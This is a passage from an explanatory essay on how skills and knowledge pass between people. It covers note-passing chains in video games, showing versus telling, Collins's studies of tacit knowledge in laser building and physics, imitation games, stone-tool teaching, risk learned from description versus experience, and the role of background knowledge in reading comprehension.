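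The first players won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation won about one and a half more than the one before. The researchers compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, both reached the same highest level on average, in about the same number of lives. The eighth person in a chain therefore did roughly as well as a lone player on her fifteenth and sixteenth lives. By the eighth generation, a typical note was six sentences long.

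This is some of the best evidence that words can replace trial, at least for rules and tactics. If anything, the comparison put the chains at a disadvantage, because each new player restarted at the first level while lone players continued from where they had died. But people with unlimited lives may have been more careless with them.

Notes helped the next player most when they described how particular objects behave or what to do about them. Sentences about the writer's own experiences or what the writer hadn't understood had no clear benefit, though the estimate is very uncertain. A player with two lives probably gains more from reading "yellow kills you" than from reading how someone found that out.

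Some players did badly, and a few couldn't pass the first level of a game that the previous person had finished. Their chains often recovered at once, because players who did badly tended to leave the note much as it was. Players who had done well changed it most.

Colas and colleagues ran similar chains of ten copies of their program, giving each copy two lives. Performance rose over the generations in all eight games that the first copy hadn't already mastered, but in two of them later copies sometimes did worse than earlier ones. In *relational*, one wrong push can make a level impossible, so a player who knows the rules may still fail. In *plaqueAttack*, the player can survive either by shooting the attackers or by winning back damaged bases. A note described only one of these methods, and the next copy then tended not to explore the other. Each copy also wrote its note from scratch,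 using its own best theory, so anything it had missed was not passed on. Colas and colleagues suggest letting learners consult several teachers.

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) asked several generations of participants to make a wheel go faster, and found that the wheels improved no faster when participants could pass on their theories. The wheel's speed depended on its moment of inertia (how far its weight sits from the axle) and its centre of mass. To measure understanding, they asked people to compare ten pairs of wheels, half differing in one property and half in the other. Most of the theories dealt with only one property, and people who inherited them explored less widely, which affected what they came to understand. Passing on advice probably worked better in the video games because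 a player can see yellow kill her, while nobody can see a moment of inertia. Advice accumulates well when each writer can check it within a couple of lives in the game.

### Telling and showing

Experienced players could also have taught newcomers by letting them watch, but this depends on the learner noticing the right thing. In *Seeing vs. Hearing*, Rowell and Jaswal (2013) compared watching with being told in a study of 72 three-year-olds. Children of this age usually expect a ball that rolls off a ramp to fall straight down, although it lands some way out. Half watched the ball land on a bunny sticker, and the other half heard the experimenter say, "It's going to land on the bunny sticker." All of them then made a prediction for a smaller ramp. Among those who had been wrong at first, more of the children who were told got it right the second time. The children who watched had the same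 information, but they had to pick it out of a quick event.

Telling also depends on the speaker and listener being able to describe the thing in the same terms. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had learners steer a robot for eight seconds at a time to collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. An object's shape and colour determined its value, but learners didn't know how. All the teachers could see the values, but only half could also see the shapes and colours. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent a message or replayed the round while the learner watched.

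| Average final score | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | 100 | 59 |
| Showing | 98 | 105 |

People with no teacher also averaged 59, so telling didn't help when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. Teachers who saw the colours could write that pink was good. The others wrote that the top left corner was best, which was no use in the next round because the objects had moved. Showing avoided this problem, because a learner could see the robot picking up pink circles even if the teacher didn't know they were pink. In the same way, a forager who recognises mushrooms by smell could teach a newcomer who goes by colour, just by picking the right ones in front of her.

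Telling works better than showing when the rule is complicated. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, varied the difficulty of the rule in a similar game with 208 pairs. An easy rule might be that blue objects are good, and a harder one that solid pink and hollow blue objects are. Telling's advantage over showing grew as the rule got harder. Learners who watched tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, for example deciding that triangles were good after seeing the teacher collect mostly triangles. A second experiment, with 284 pairs, confirmed that hiding the shapes and colours from teachers made telling much less effective but did not harm showing. With the harder rule, showing was easy for the teachers but difficult for the learners, who had to work out the rule themselves. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent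 systems* (2023) describes the same pattern in simulated learners, with showing more effective on easy tasks and telling more effective on hard ones.

Three quarters of the demonstrations in the second experiment achieved the highest possible score, with no visible attempt to make the rule clearer. People can do better by taking detours that draw attention to something without words. In the maze-like task of *Showing versus Doing*, those who knew they were teaching visited more of the coloured tiles that the learner was unsure about, and retraced their steps 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times for people who were only doing the task.

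A learner who watches a teacher may not need to think about what the teacher believes, though the rule of Colas and colleagues requires it. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) simulated learners searching a grid for rewards alongside an expert. Some of them just tended to move towards the expert, which took them to useful places. Those that also built a map of the grid ended up with one more like the expert's than lone learners did, and they kept improving after the expert left. Followers that only formed habits, without a map, did worse after the expert left than learners that had never had an expert. The expert helped followers mainly by leading them to useful experience, and they needed some way of learning from it.

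## Which skills and judgements are hard to pass on in words?

Experts sometimes show a newcomer what to do because they cannot explain it. An experienced forager may recognise a sickener mushroom at a glance but, when asked how, say only that it looks wrong. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists rely on such *tacit knowledge*. Polanyi's best-known summary is "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of recognising faces. People can pick a friend out of a large crowd but can seldom say which features they go by, and a stranger given their best description would probably miss the friend.

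Polanyi's remark covers both knowledge that nobody could put into words and knowledge that nobody has put into words yet. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, includes both when he defines tacit knowledge as whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot pass on, or have not passed on, in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions. Only knowledge that nobody could put into words permanently limits what a story can teach.

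### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Ryle argued that skill must be more than knowledge of facts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several readings of his argument. On one reading, he was arguing against the idea that people act intelligently by first contemplating a relevant truth and then applying it. A chess player, for example, would recall a maxim about protecting her king and then move. But she can choose her maxims well or badly. To choose one intelligently, she would first have to contemplate another truth, about which maxims suit which positions. Choosing that truth intelligently would require contemplating yet another, and so on without end, so she could never move.

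*Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson, 2001) revived the opposing view and rejected this argument. The argument assumes that people use know-how in everything they do, which is plausible only for things they do intentionally. Digesting food, for example, takes no know-how. The argument also assumes that people must contemplate a fact before they can use it, but a woman leaving a room uses her knowledge that the door opens inwards without stopping to consider it. If she did contemplate it in some sense, she did so automatically and needed no further know-how, so the regress never starts.

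The objection works against this version of Ryle's argument, but it does not help the pupil who is learning to swim. *Know How*, a review of Stanley's later book on the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes his case as powerful but says he explains surprisingly little about what a "way" of doing something is, which is the important part for anyone hoping to learn from a story.

Stanley and Williamson also mention a ski instructor who knows how to perform a stunt that she can't perform herself. Other philosophers reply that knowing how to do something requires being able to do it. Whoever is right about the word "know", the instructor can do some useful things, such as spotting a pupil's mistake, without being able to do the stunt. Collins has studied both kinds of ability, beginning with people who needed to make something work.

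### Building a laser from instructions

In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new kind of gas laser called the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser. He later interviewed people at five more in North America. The laser sends very short pulses of electricity through carbon dioxide at about normal air pressure. Longer pulses would turn into a spark instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it two years later. Because a laser either works or doesn't, it was easy to test whether a laboratory had learned to build one.

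Several groups had tried to build a TEA laser from the considerable literature on it, but Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reports that nobody he had spoken to had succeeded using written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve links he traced involved somebody moving to another laboratory for a longer period. Two scientists told him about failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

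In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the documents left out. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but then the wire to the top electrode would be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

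Builders could also take instructions too seriously. One laboratory supplied the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to do so failed. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

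Much of the knowledge missing from the articles could have been written down, although the study is often taken to show that some knowledge can't be. The laboratories were competing, and a member of the Canadian group admitted that its articles never contained enough for anyone else to build the laser. Another scientist said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Telephone calls also consist of words, but they let a caller ask about her own half-built laser, which a reader can't do. When an unusually detailed article finally appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, an American group that set out to follow it began by ringing the scientists who wrote it to check the measurements.

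In 2001 Collins sorted the knowledge that passes between laboratories by personal contact into five kinds. Better writing could help convey some of them much more than others.

| Kind | Why the learner lacks it | Could words supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise the learner needs telling, and the learner doesn't know what to ask | Yes, once somebody notices |
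| Ostensive | The learner has to see it, feel it or have someone point to it | Not by themselves |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without knowing that it matters | Only after someone discovers that it matters |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, as when they form grammatical sentences | Perhaps never |

The capacitor seems to be a case of mismatched salience, and the instruction "keep that wire short" would have solved the problem. Collins's example in 2001 was measuring how long a sapphire crystal rings after it is set vibrating. Physicists in Moscow had been reporting extremely long ringing times for about 20 years, and nobody in the West could match them. The method involves hanging the crystal in a loop of fine thread so that it loses almost no energy to the thread. A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then spent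 a week in Glasgow, but neither visit succeeded. They got a comparable result in June 1999, after he had worked beside them for another week. One of the Glasgow team later repeated it in California with no Russian present.

Part of the secret was grease on the thread. According to an editorial in Nature, the Western researchers struggled with various lubricants for years before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The trick can be explained in one sentence, but it stayed tacit because nobody had thought it worth mentioning.

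The visits also convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian results were genuine, before they had seen any high readings, because they had watched how carefully the Russians worked. Without that trust, they might have stopped believing that the method worked and given up, and a written description of it would have been of little use to them.

### Talking like a physicist

The people with "all the particulars" may have known a great deal about lasers, even though they could not teach anyone to build one. From the mid-1990s Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and found he could join in their technical arguments although he did no physics. He called this *interactional expertise*, fluency in the language of a skilled group that a person can acquire by talking with its members, without practising the skill.

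*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) includes part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins was putting the case of a critic within the project, who thought that a 40-metre prototype needed more research first. Barish answered that the prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to the necessary level, and that the hundredfold increase in length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", which the large detectors would need to have enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that power recycling could introduce noise that the prototype had never shown, though he regarded such noise as a technical nuisance and not a fundamental problem.

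In notes for publication, Collins stopped the transcript just before his question and challenged readers to guess it. He suspected that a clear explanation of the physics would have left them feeling that they knew as much as he did, but that most would find they couldn't continue the argument. Collins had years of conversation in which physicists corrected him, while a reader of one good book about gravitational waves has only a told account.

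Collins and Robert Evans believe that people can come to understand a practice through conversation but can't learn how to do it that way, though this understanding can be good enough for technical judgements. Collins later tried to use his knowledge of physics to work out some principles of data analysis, ended up disagreeing with the physicists, and now calls the attempt futile.

### Can a judge tell the difference?

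To test for interactional expertise, Collins and Evans adapted the *imitation game*, the forerunner of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge from a group sends typed questions to two hidden people. One belongs to the group and answers honestly, while the other pretends to belong. If the pretender is fluent enough, the judge cannot tell them apart.

In the best-known of these experiments, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins, who reports that they were "indistinguishable from color perceivers" and attributes this to a lifetime of hearing colour perceivers talk. But talking like someone who sees red is different from being able to imagine red, which is what Mary gains on the ability view.

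Collins also passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in the mid-2000s, under favourable rules. Judges could not ask mathematical or personal questions, and editors removed obvious signs of style from the answers. He then took a more elaborate test with eight technical questions, which he describes in *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics*. His marks compared well with those of physicists in the field and were markedly better than those of the other groups, including physicists from other fields and sociologists.

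When Collins and colleagues ran the game with blind people, the blind players did better at passing as sighted than sighted people did at passing as blind. The theory predicts this, because blind people live among sighted people and hear them talk every day, while most sighted people rarely talk to anyone blind.

In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) tested the same prediction with a standard task. They asked eight sighted people and eight people blind from birth or early childhood, most of whom had some remaining vision, to describe how they would cross a busy junction. Each person did this once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who rarely met anyone blind, and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around. They read or listened to the descriptions one at a time and decided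 whether each was genuine. The table gives their sensitivity, where 0 means guessing. A judge with a sensitivity of 1 and no leaning towards either answer would be right about 69 per cent of the time.

| Judges | Telling blind people from sighted pretenders | Telling sighted people from blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 (could be chance) |
| Specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
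| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

As expected, blind judges were the best at catching sighted pretenders. One blind participant described listening for cars turning across her path, lining herself up with the kerb and waving a hand so that drivers would notice her. Specialists who work with blind people were not significantly better than other sighted people at spotting sighted pretenders. Sighted judges also caught blind pretenders clearly more often than chance, which was unexpected because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives.

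Arsal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people can acquire the tacit knowledge of another group through immersion. Their figures support a weaker claim, that immersion helps but members of the group can often still detect an outsider. The task may also have measured acting and effort, not just knowledge. Blind people's honest descriptions averaged 338 words, compared with 184 for the sighted pretenders, so a judge could have done fairly well by trusting the longer ones.

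Collins and Evans call it a "bold conjecture" that someone who has only talked with experts could match them in every test of language, and they say it may be wrong. The conjecture is also hard to test, because someone who fails may not have talked with the experts for long enough, and someone who passes may have picked up some of the practice along the way.

### What speech adds to a lesson in stone tools

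The laser builders differed in many ways besides how they had learned, but an experiment can hold other factors constant. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, had 184 students make the oldest widespread type of stone tool, a sharp flake struck from a lump of flint with a hammerstone. Early humans and their relatives were making such flakes two and a half million years ago. Striking one takes more than simple banging, because the blow has to land close to the edge of the flint, where two faces meet at a suitable angle.

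Each pupil had five minutes to learn, with flint and a hammerstone to practise with, and then made as many good flakes as possible from a fresh piece of flint. Morgan and colleagues varied how much contact pupils had with their tutor. Most pupils then became tutors, in chains of up to ten people, and the researchers paid tutors more if their pupils did well. The figures are estimates for the first pupil in a chain, whose tutor was a trained experimenter.

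| What the pupil had | Usable flakes | Total quality | Chance that a blow gave a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor's finished flakes | 15.8 | 13.0 | 3% |
| A view of the tutor at work | 18.3 | 15.7 | 4% |
| A tutor who could slow down and adjust the pupil's grip | 19.6 | 15.4 | 6% |
| A tutor who could also gesture | 21.7 | 19.8 | 7% |
| A tutor who could also speak | 25.2 | 23.6 | 10% |

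Watching alone hardly helped, probably because the blow is too quick for a beginner to see what matters. Speech helped most. Pupils whose tutor could speak scored nearly twice as high for quality as those who had only finished flakes to study. In the transcripts, tutors pass on abstract ideas such as the "platform angle", the angle at the edge where the blow lands. Morgan and colleagues suggest that such labels divide the task into parts, direct a pupil's attention to the important ones, and help her teach others later.

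The comparison between speech and gesture is the least secure. The evidence for speech is strong across the six measures, but each condition had only six chains, and *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* raises doubts about how clearly speech outdid gesture.

The benefit also faded quickly. By the fifth person in a chain, pupils whose tutors could speak did about as well as pupils who had no tutor. Tutors said less as the chain went on, and less of it was correct. Advice about the angle soon disappeared, while advice about striking near the edge lasted longer. The video-game notes improved as players passed them on, but these tutors had practised for only a few minutes and taught from memory. Morgan and colleagues think longer practice between lessons would have preserved more.

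Every pupil practised with a stone, so the experiment measured what words add to practice, not what they can teach without it. Words made the practice more efficient, much as advice did in all but the fastest video games. Stone-workers still need years to master the craft.

### When a few tries mislead

More first-hand experience is nearly always better for learning a skill. But a person judging the chance of a rare event can try something several times and still learn less than she would have from one sentence.

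Suppose a certain mushroom causes sickness at random in one meal out of ten. The chance of seven safe meals is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so nearly half of the people who eat it seven times will never be ill and may conclude that it is harmless. Another 37 per cent will be ill exactly once and could reasonably put the risk at one in seven, or 14 per cent. The other 15 per cent will be ill at least twice and put it at 29 per cent or more. These estimates average out at the true figure of 10 per cent, but no single eater arrives at that figure, while someone can learn it immediately from a guide that states the risk.

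People tend to choose differently when they are told the odds than when they learn them from experience. Psychologists call this the *description–experience gap*. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) told half of their 100 participants the odds of various gambles. The other half could sample the outcomes by pressing two buttons as often as they liked before making a choice that counted. They typically stopped after about 15 presses, roughly seven for each button. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble was chosen by 36 per cent of those who knew the odds and 72 per cent of those who had sampled. Many of the samplers had presumably never seen the large loss.

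Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled more than 70,000 such choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*. The gap was robust, though its size depended on the kind of gamble. Its largest cause was that people sampled too little, but some of it remained even when their samples matched the true odds. People therefore seem to treat a risk they have read about differently from one they have watched.

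A description is most useful when the event is rare and each try is risky. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-ten event at least once, a person needs 29 tries. For a one-in-a-thousand event she needs about 3,000, which is more than any mushroom eater will make, though a poisons centre can count that many cases. But the description has to come from someone who did the counting. The forager who talks about his cousin is describing a single case, so his listener learns that the mushroom can make people ill but not how often.

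## Why do listeners understand the same story differently?

Two listeners can also come away from the forager's one case with different ideas of what happened, because each may add details the forager didn't mention. A cook may focus on the word "raw" and think of boiling. A nurse may suspect that people who eat mushrooms on a dare have been drinking, and that the beer did some of the damage.

Psychologists who study reading explain such differences by separating what a text states from how a reader understands it. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson use the term *textbase* for the meaning expressed in the text, which consists of its ideas and the links between them. To understand more than that, a reader has to build a *situation model* by combining the textbase with what she already knows.

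Their simplest example is a pair of sentences: "The turtle sat on a log. A fish swam under the log." Most readers know at once that the turtle was above the fish, though that isn't in either sentence. They could reason it out in steps (the turtle is higher than the log, and the log is higher than the fish), but they usually see it by picturing the scene.

For example, a school text about the heart explains that blood flows from the atria down into the ventricles through valves, which open in one direction like trapdoors. A reader who remembers that the atria are the upper chambers can picture where the valves are and infer that a leaky one would let blood flow back up. Someone who remembers nothing about the chambers could still repeat the sentences and say that they are about valves, but could not correctly infer how the heart works, much like the listener who could pass a quiz on the word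 "emetic" but would not expect anybody to be sick.

### How words settle into a meaning

In *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (1988), the psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed that readers understand a text in two quick stages. He called this the *construction–integration model* and summarized it in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension* (2005).

During construction, the reader turns the words into *propositions*, small units of meaning such as "the turtle sits on the log". Each proposition activates other ideas in her concept network, relevant or not. "Log" may bring to mind firewood and ships' captains as well as ponds. During integration, ideas that fit together strengthen each other, and the others fade. The ideas still active when the network settles make up her understanding of the text, and many of them came from her own concept network rather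 than the text.

Two readers can understand the same phrase differently. *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension* (Steffensen, 1981) describes an experiment in which two groups of American eighth-graders, black students from the inner city and white students from the countryside, read a story about *sounding*, a ritual exchange of insults that was common mainly in black inner-city communities. The story includes the phrase "the dozens were flying", where "the dozens" is another name for the insult game.

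Take a reader who knows the game. "Dozens" makes her think of insults, and "flying" makes her think of fists as well, so two interpretations start out equally active, at 0.5 each. Suppose that in each round of integration the text adds 0.3 to the insult game, which fits it well, and 0.1 to a fight, which fits it badly. Each interpretation also loses half of its rival's current activation, and anything below zero counts as zero. (The numbers are invented, and Kintsch's model does this kind of sum for many ideas at once.)

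| Round | Insult game | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0 |

After three rounds she has dropped the fight interpretation, and she may never notice that she considered it. A reader who has never heard of the game knows "dozens" only as a large number. For him the fight interpretation gains 0.1 in every round. The text supports it just as weakly as before, but he settles on it because he has no other. Yamaguchi and Sugio made the same point about observation.

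The students' memories of the story fit this account. A rural student wrongly added a fistfight, recalling, "Then the fists were flying by the dozens." An inner-city student wrote that the others "started to join in on the signifying". The word "signifying" was not in the original, but it is a correct name for this kind of verbal play.

The outcome of the example depends on the numbers chosen for it, and this weakness applies to some extent to any model with so many adjustable links. The claim about timing is easier to test. If readers first activate all the possible meanings and only then select those that fit, the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word should be active briefly even when the context rules it out.

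Till, Mross and Kintsch (1988), in *Time course of priming for associate and inference words*, found that readers activate the meanings of words before they infer what a text implies. They showed people texts in rapid succession on a screen and, shortly after an ambiguous word such as "mint", a string of letters. People had to decide whether the letters formed a word, which they do faster if a related meaning is already active. Between 200 and 400 milliseconds after the ambiguous word, people were generally quicker to recognise words related to either of its meanings, such as "money" or "candy". After a longer gap, they were quicker only with words related to the meaning that fitted the text. Words for things the text only implied had no advantage at first but did after a second. So readers seem to take about a second to infer something the writer left unsaid.

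Once a reader decides that a story is about the insult game or a fight, her general knowledge of such events affects how she understands the sentences that follow. Psychologists call an organised piece of general knowledge a *schema*. Kintsch treats a schema as one strong influence among several, whereas some early theorists thought it blocked every inference that didn't fit it. Kintsch tried his model on an eight-sentence story about a woman who becomes annoyed on a trip to the grocery store. The shopping schema linked the parts of the story, but her annoyance also stayed in the model's memory, even though it isn't part of that schema. A listener who starts with the wrong schema can therefore still correct her understanding if the story includes enough details that don't fit.

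### Knowing the topic in time

On this account, knowledge helps listeners only if it is active as they hear the words. In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson tested this with passages that are almost impossible to follow without a hint about the subject. One, about washing clothes, includes the advice "First you arrange things into different groups depending on their makeup."

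InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* describes how 52 people heard the passage on tape and then wrote down what they could remember. Two judges scored their answers against a list of 18 ideas. The experimenters told 18 of the listeners the topic beforehand, told 17 afterwards and never told the other 17. People who knew the topic beforehand recalled about twice as many ideas as the others, and learning it afterwards did not help.

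Another passage begins with the statement that the sound wouldn't carry if the balloons popped. The passage makes sense to anyone who has seen the accompanying picture, in which a man with a guitar serenades a woman high up in a building through a loudspeaker held up by balloons. Nail IB's *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension* gives the average number of ideas people recalled, out of 14.

| What listeners had | Ideas recalled |
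|---|---|
| The passage, once | 3.6 |
| The passage, twice | 3.8 |
| The picture afterwards | 3.6 |
| Beforehand, a picture of the same objects in a different arrangement | 4.0 |
| The full picture beforehand | 8.0 |

Listeners needed to know how the objects in the passage fitted together. Hearing the passage again hardly helped, and neither did knowing only which objects it involved.

Knowing that the passage was about laundry must have helped people mostly while they were listening, because those who learned the topic afterwards gained nothing. Someone who knows the topic could guess parts of the passage without remembering them, since washing clothes usually involves piles, but the people who learned it afterwards could have guessed just as well.

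All the listeners presumably knew how to wash clothes, so *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning* (2021) uses the experiment to argue that people have to activate what they know before it can affect their learning. It adds that children are especially likely to fail to do this. Ordinary speakers make it easy by saying "clothes" and "washing". Bransford and Johnson had to remove nearly every noun that would have revealed the subject, so their experiments don't show how often this failure happens in real life. They do suggest that a storyteller with a puzzled audience should explain what the story is about instead of repeating it.

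### Readers with different pasts

Bransford and Johnson decided who got the clue, but in everyday life listeners bring their own. In 1977, Richard Anderson and colleagues wrote two passages that each made sense in two ways. In one, a man called Rocky is planning his escape, either from a wrestling hold or from prison. In the other, some friends have met either to play cards or to rehearse music. *The Effect of Background Knowledge on Young Children's Comprehension* (Pearson, Hansen and Gordon, 1979) reports that physical-education students took the passages to be about wrestling and cards, while music students took them to be about a prison break and a rehearsal.

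The physical-education students read the passages in a physical-education class and the music students in a music class. The classroom may therefore have influenced their interpretations, as a hint from an experimenter would, in addition to their years of training. In Kintsch's model, either could lead a reader to favor one interpretation, so the result supports the model but doesn't separate the effects of classroom and training.

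In 1979, Margaret Steffensen and two colleagues asked adults from India and the United States to read two letters, one about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding, and then reproduce each as exactly as they could. Each group read the letter from its own culture faster and recalled more of its ideas correctly. With the foreign letter, people made more mistakes that seriously changed the meaning. Because both groups read both letters, a difference in the letters' difficulty or the groups' memory can't explain the pattern.

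Steffensen explains how such a mistake could begin. The Indian letter mentions that the marriage was arranged only a month before, and that the bridegroom asked to see his fiancée before the wedding. An American reader may take "arranged" to mean that somebody had booked the hall. The bridegroom's request then makes no sense, and the reader must either reinterpret the earlier passage or forget the request.

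People also added more to the letter from their own culture, inventing details that suited such a wedding. So the readers who understood a letter best also added the most to it. Their additions are hard to catch because anyone who shares their background will find them plausible. Steffensen and another colleague found the same three effects when American and Australian Aboriginal women listened to stories about illness and treatment, some based on Western medicine and some on Aboriginal beliefs.

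By 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had given students a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and asked them to recall it. *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* (2026) reports that the students changed the order of events, added causes they felt were missing and left out what didn't fit their expectations. Later researchers found the same kinds of distortion when people recalled the story alone or in pairs. The supernatural parts were distorted most, according to *Between the lines* (2026), and the tale came to resemble a conventional English story.

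These texts were all chosen or written to be understood in different ways. Steffensen gives an example that wasn't, Kingsley Amis's novel *Lucky Jim*. British readers find a story about class, in which a history lecturer with a flat northern voice and a degree from Leicester clashes with a professor who plays the recorder. American academics, she thinks, tend to find a story about a clumsy young man trying to get tenure. Many of them know that Britain has a class system, but tenure occurs to them first and fits the plot well enough that they never look for another reading. This is only one critic's impression, but if she is right, readers can have the relevant knowledge and not use it, even with a whole novel of hints.

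Conversation protects against misunderstanding better than writing does. A speaker can see when a listener looks lost, and a listener can ask questions, as the laser builders did by telephone. A writer has to guess what readers know, and when she guesses wrong, nobody corrects the misunderstanding.

### How much does knowledge matter?

The wedding letters show that background makes a difference, but not how much it matters compared with other things, such as reading ability. Pearson and colleagues asked 25 American second-graders eight questions about spiders and picked the ten who knew most and the ten who knew least. The two groups had similar reading scores and IQs. All 20 then read a passage about spiders and answered 12 questions. Those who knew more got 7.5 right on average, and the others got 4.8.

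Six of the questions had answers stated in the passage, and six required children to infer the answer by combining the passage with something they already knew. Children who knew more about spiders did reliably better on the inference questions but not on the stated-fact questions, as one would expect if knowledge mainly helps to build a situation model. However, the difference between these two effects could be due to chance, so Pearson and colleagues had evidence that knowledge helps with inferences, but not that it helps more with inferences than with stated facts.

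The study teachers hear about most often is Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie's 1988 baseball study. Middle-school students read an account of half an inning and then took several tests of what they had understood and remembered. The researchers divided them into four groups of 16, according to whether they were good or poor readers and whether they knew much or little about baseball. Students who knew a lot about baseball did much better than those who knew little, but the difference between good and poor readers was not statistically significant. People often conclude that knowing about a subject can make up for reading badly, or even that it matters more than reading well.

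In *Some context on context*, Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn (2020) argue that the study supports neither conclusion. It did not find a difference between good and poor readers, but its groups of 16 were too small to reveal a modest one. Recht and Leslie also required even the poor readers to score above the 30th percentile in vocabulary, so that they would not have trouble recognising the words. This excluded the children who struggled most, and Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn think the two groups therefore hardly differed in skill. They add that anyone could have predicted that baseball fans remember more about baseball.

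The criticism seems right about reading skill. If a child can't read "shortstop", knowing what a shortstop does won't help much. But the finding, though obvious, is useful for explaining why listeners differ. Among children who could all read the words reasonably well, knowing the game made a difference large enough to show up clearly even in small groups. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn say the results would have been the same if somebody had read the account aloud.

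*Content knowledge and comprehension* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 108 studies, with 68,301 participants, that measured both how much people knew about a subject and how well they understood texts. The average correlation was 0.41, so differences in knowledge were associated with about 17 per cent (0.41 squared) of the variation in comprehension. That is a substantial share, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The correlation was the same for listening as for reading, so it can't be just because knowledgeable people are better at decoding print.

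People who understand what they read also learn more from it, so a correlation between knowledge and understanding can't show that knowledge improves understanding. The review therefore also combined 55 studies, with 18,540 participants, in which researchers taught people about a subject or got them to think about what they already knew. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome or type of study | Effect |
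|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | 1.36 |
| Reading comprehension, all studies | 0.44 |
| Reading comprehension, on tests the researchers wrote | 0.51 |
| Reading comprehension, on standardised tests | 0.21 |
| Reading comprehension, after activating knowledge | 0.66 |
| Reading comprehension, after building new knowledge | 0.19 |

People learned a great deal about the subject from the lessons, but their reading improved much less. With an effect of 0.44, an average student would end up ahead of about 67 per cent of those who had no such lessons. On standardised tests, the figure would be about 58 per cent. The smaller gain on those tests is not surprising, because a child who has learned about volcanoes has no advantage when the passage is about bees. Lessons did not reliably improve listening comprehension (the effect was 0.13), but few studies had measured it.

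Activating knowledge had more than three times the effect of building it, which agrees with Bransford and Johnson. But reminding pupils of what they know works only if someone has already taught it to them, so schools should not stop teaching facts. The average effect also depends on the design of the studies. Those with an "N of 1" design, which rest on a single case, gave an effect of 0.67, while the others gave only 0.18.

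Understanding may not rise steadily with knowledge either. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension* reports that Tenaha O'Reilly and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service found a threshold of knowledge below which students will probably have trouble understanding a text on the subject. The reader who had never heard of the dozens was below it for that phrase, and being a better reader would have helped him only if the rest of the story made the phrase's meaning clear.

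### Forty listeners and one telephone call

A weakness of most of these studies is that they rely on what people wrote or answered afterwards. The student who recalled flying fists may have read the story correctly, forgotten part of it and filled the gap with a guess. Brain scans can show whether brain activity already differs between people with different interpretations while they are listening, though not what each person is thinking.

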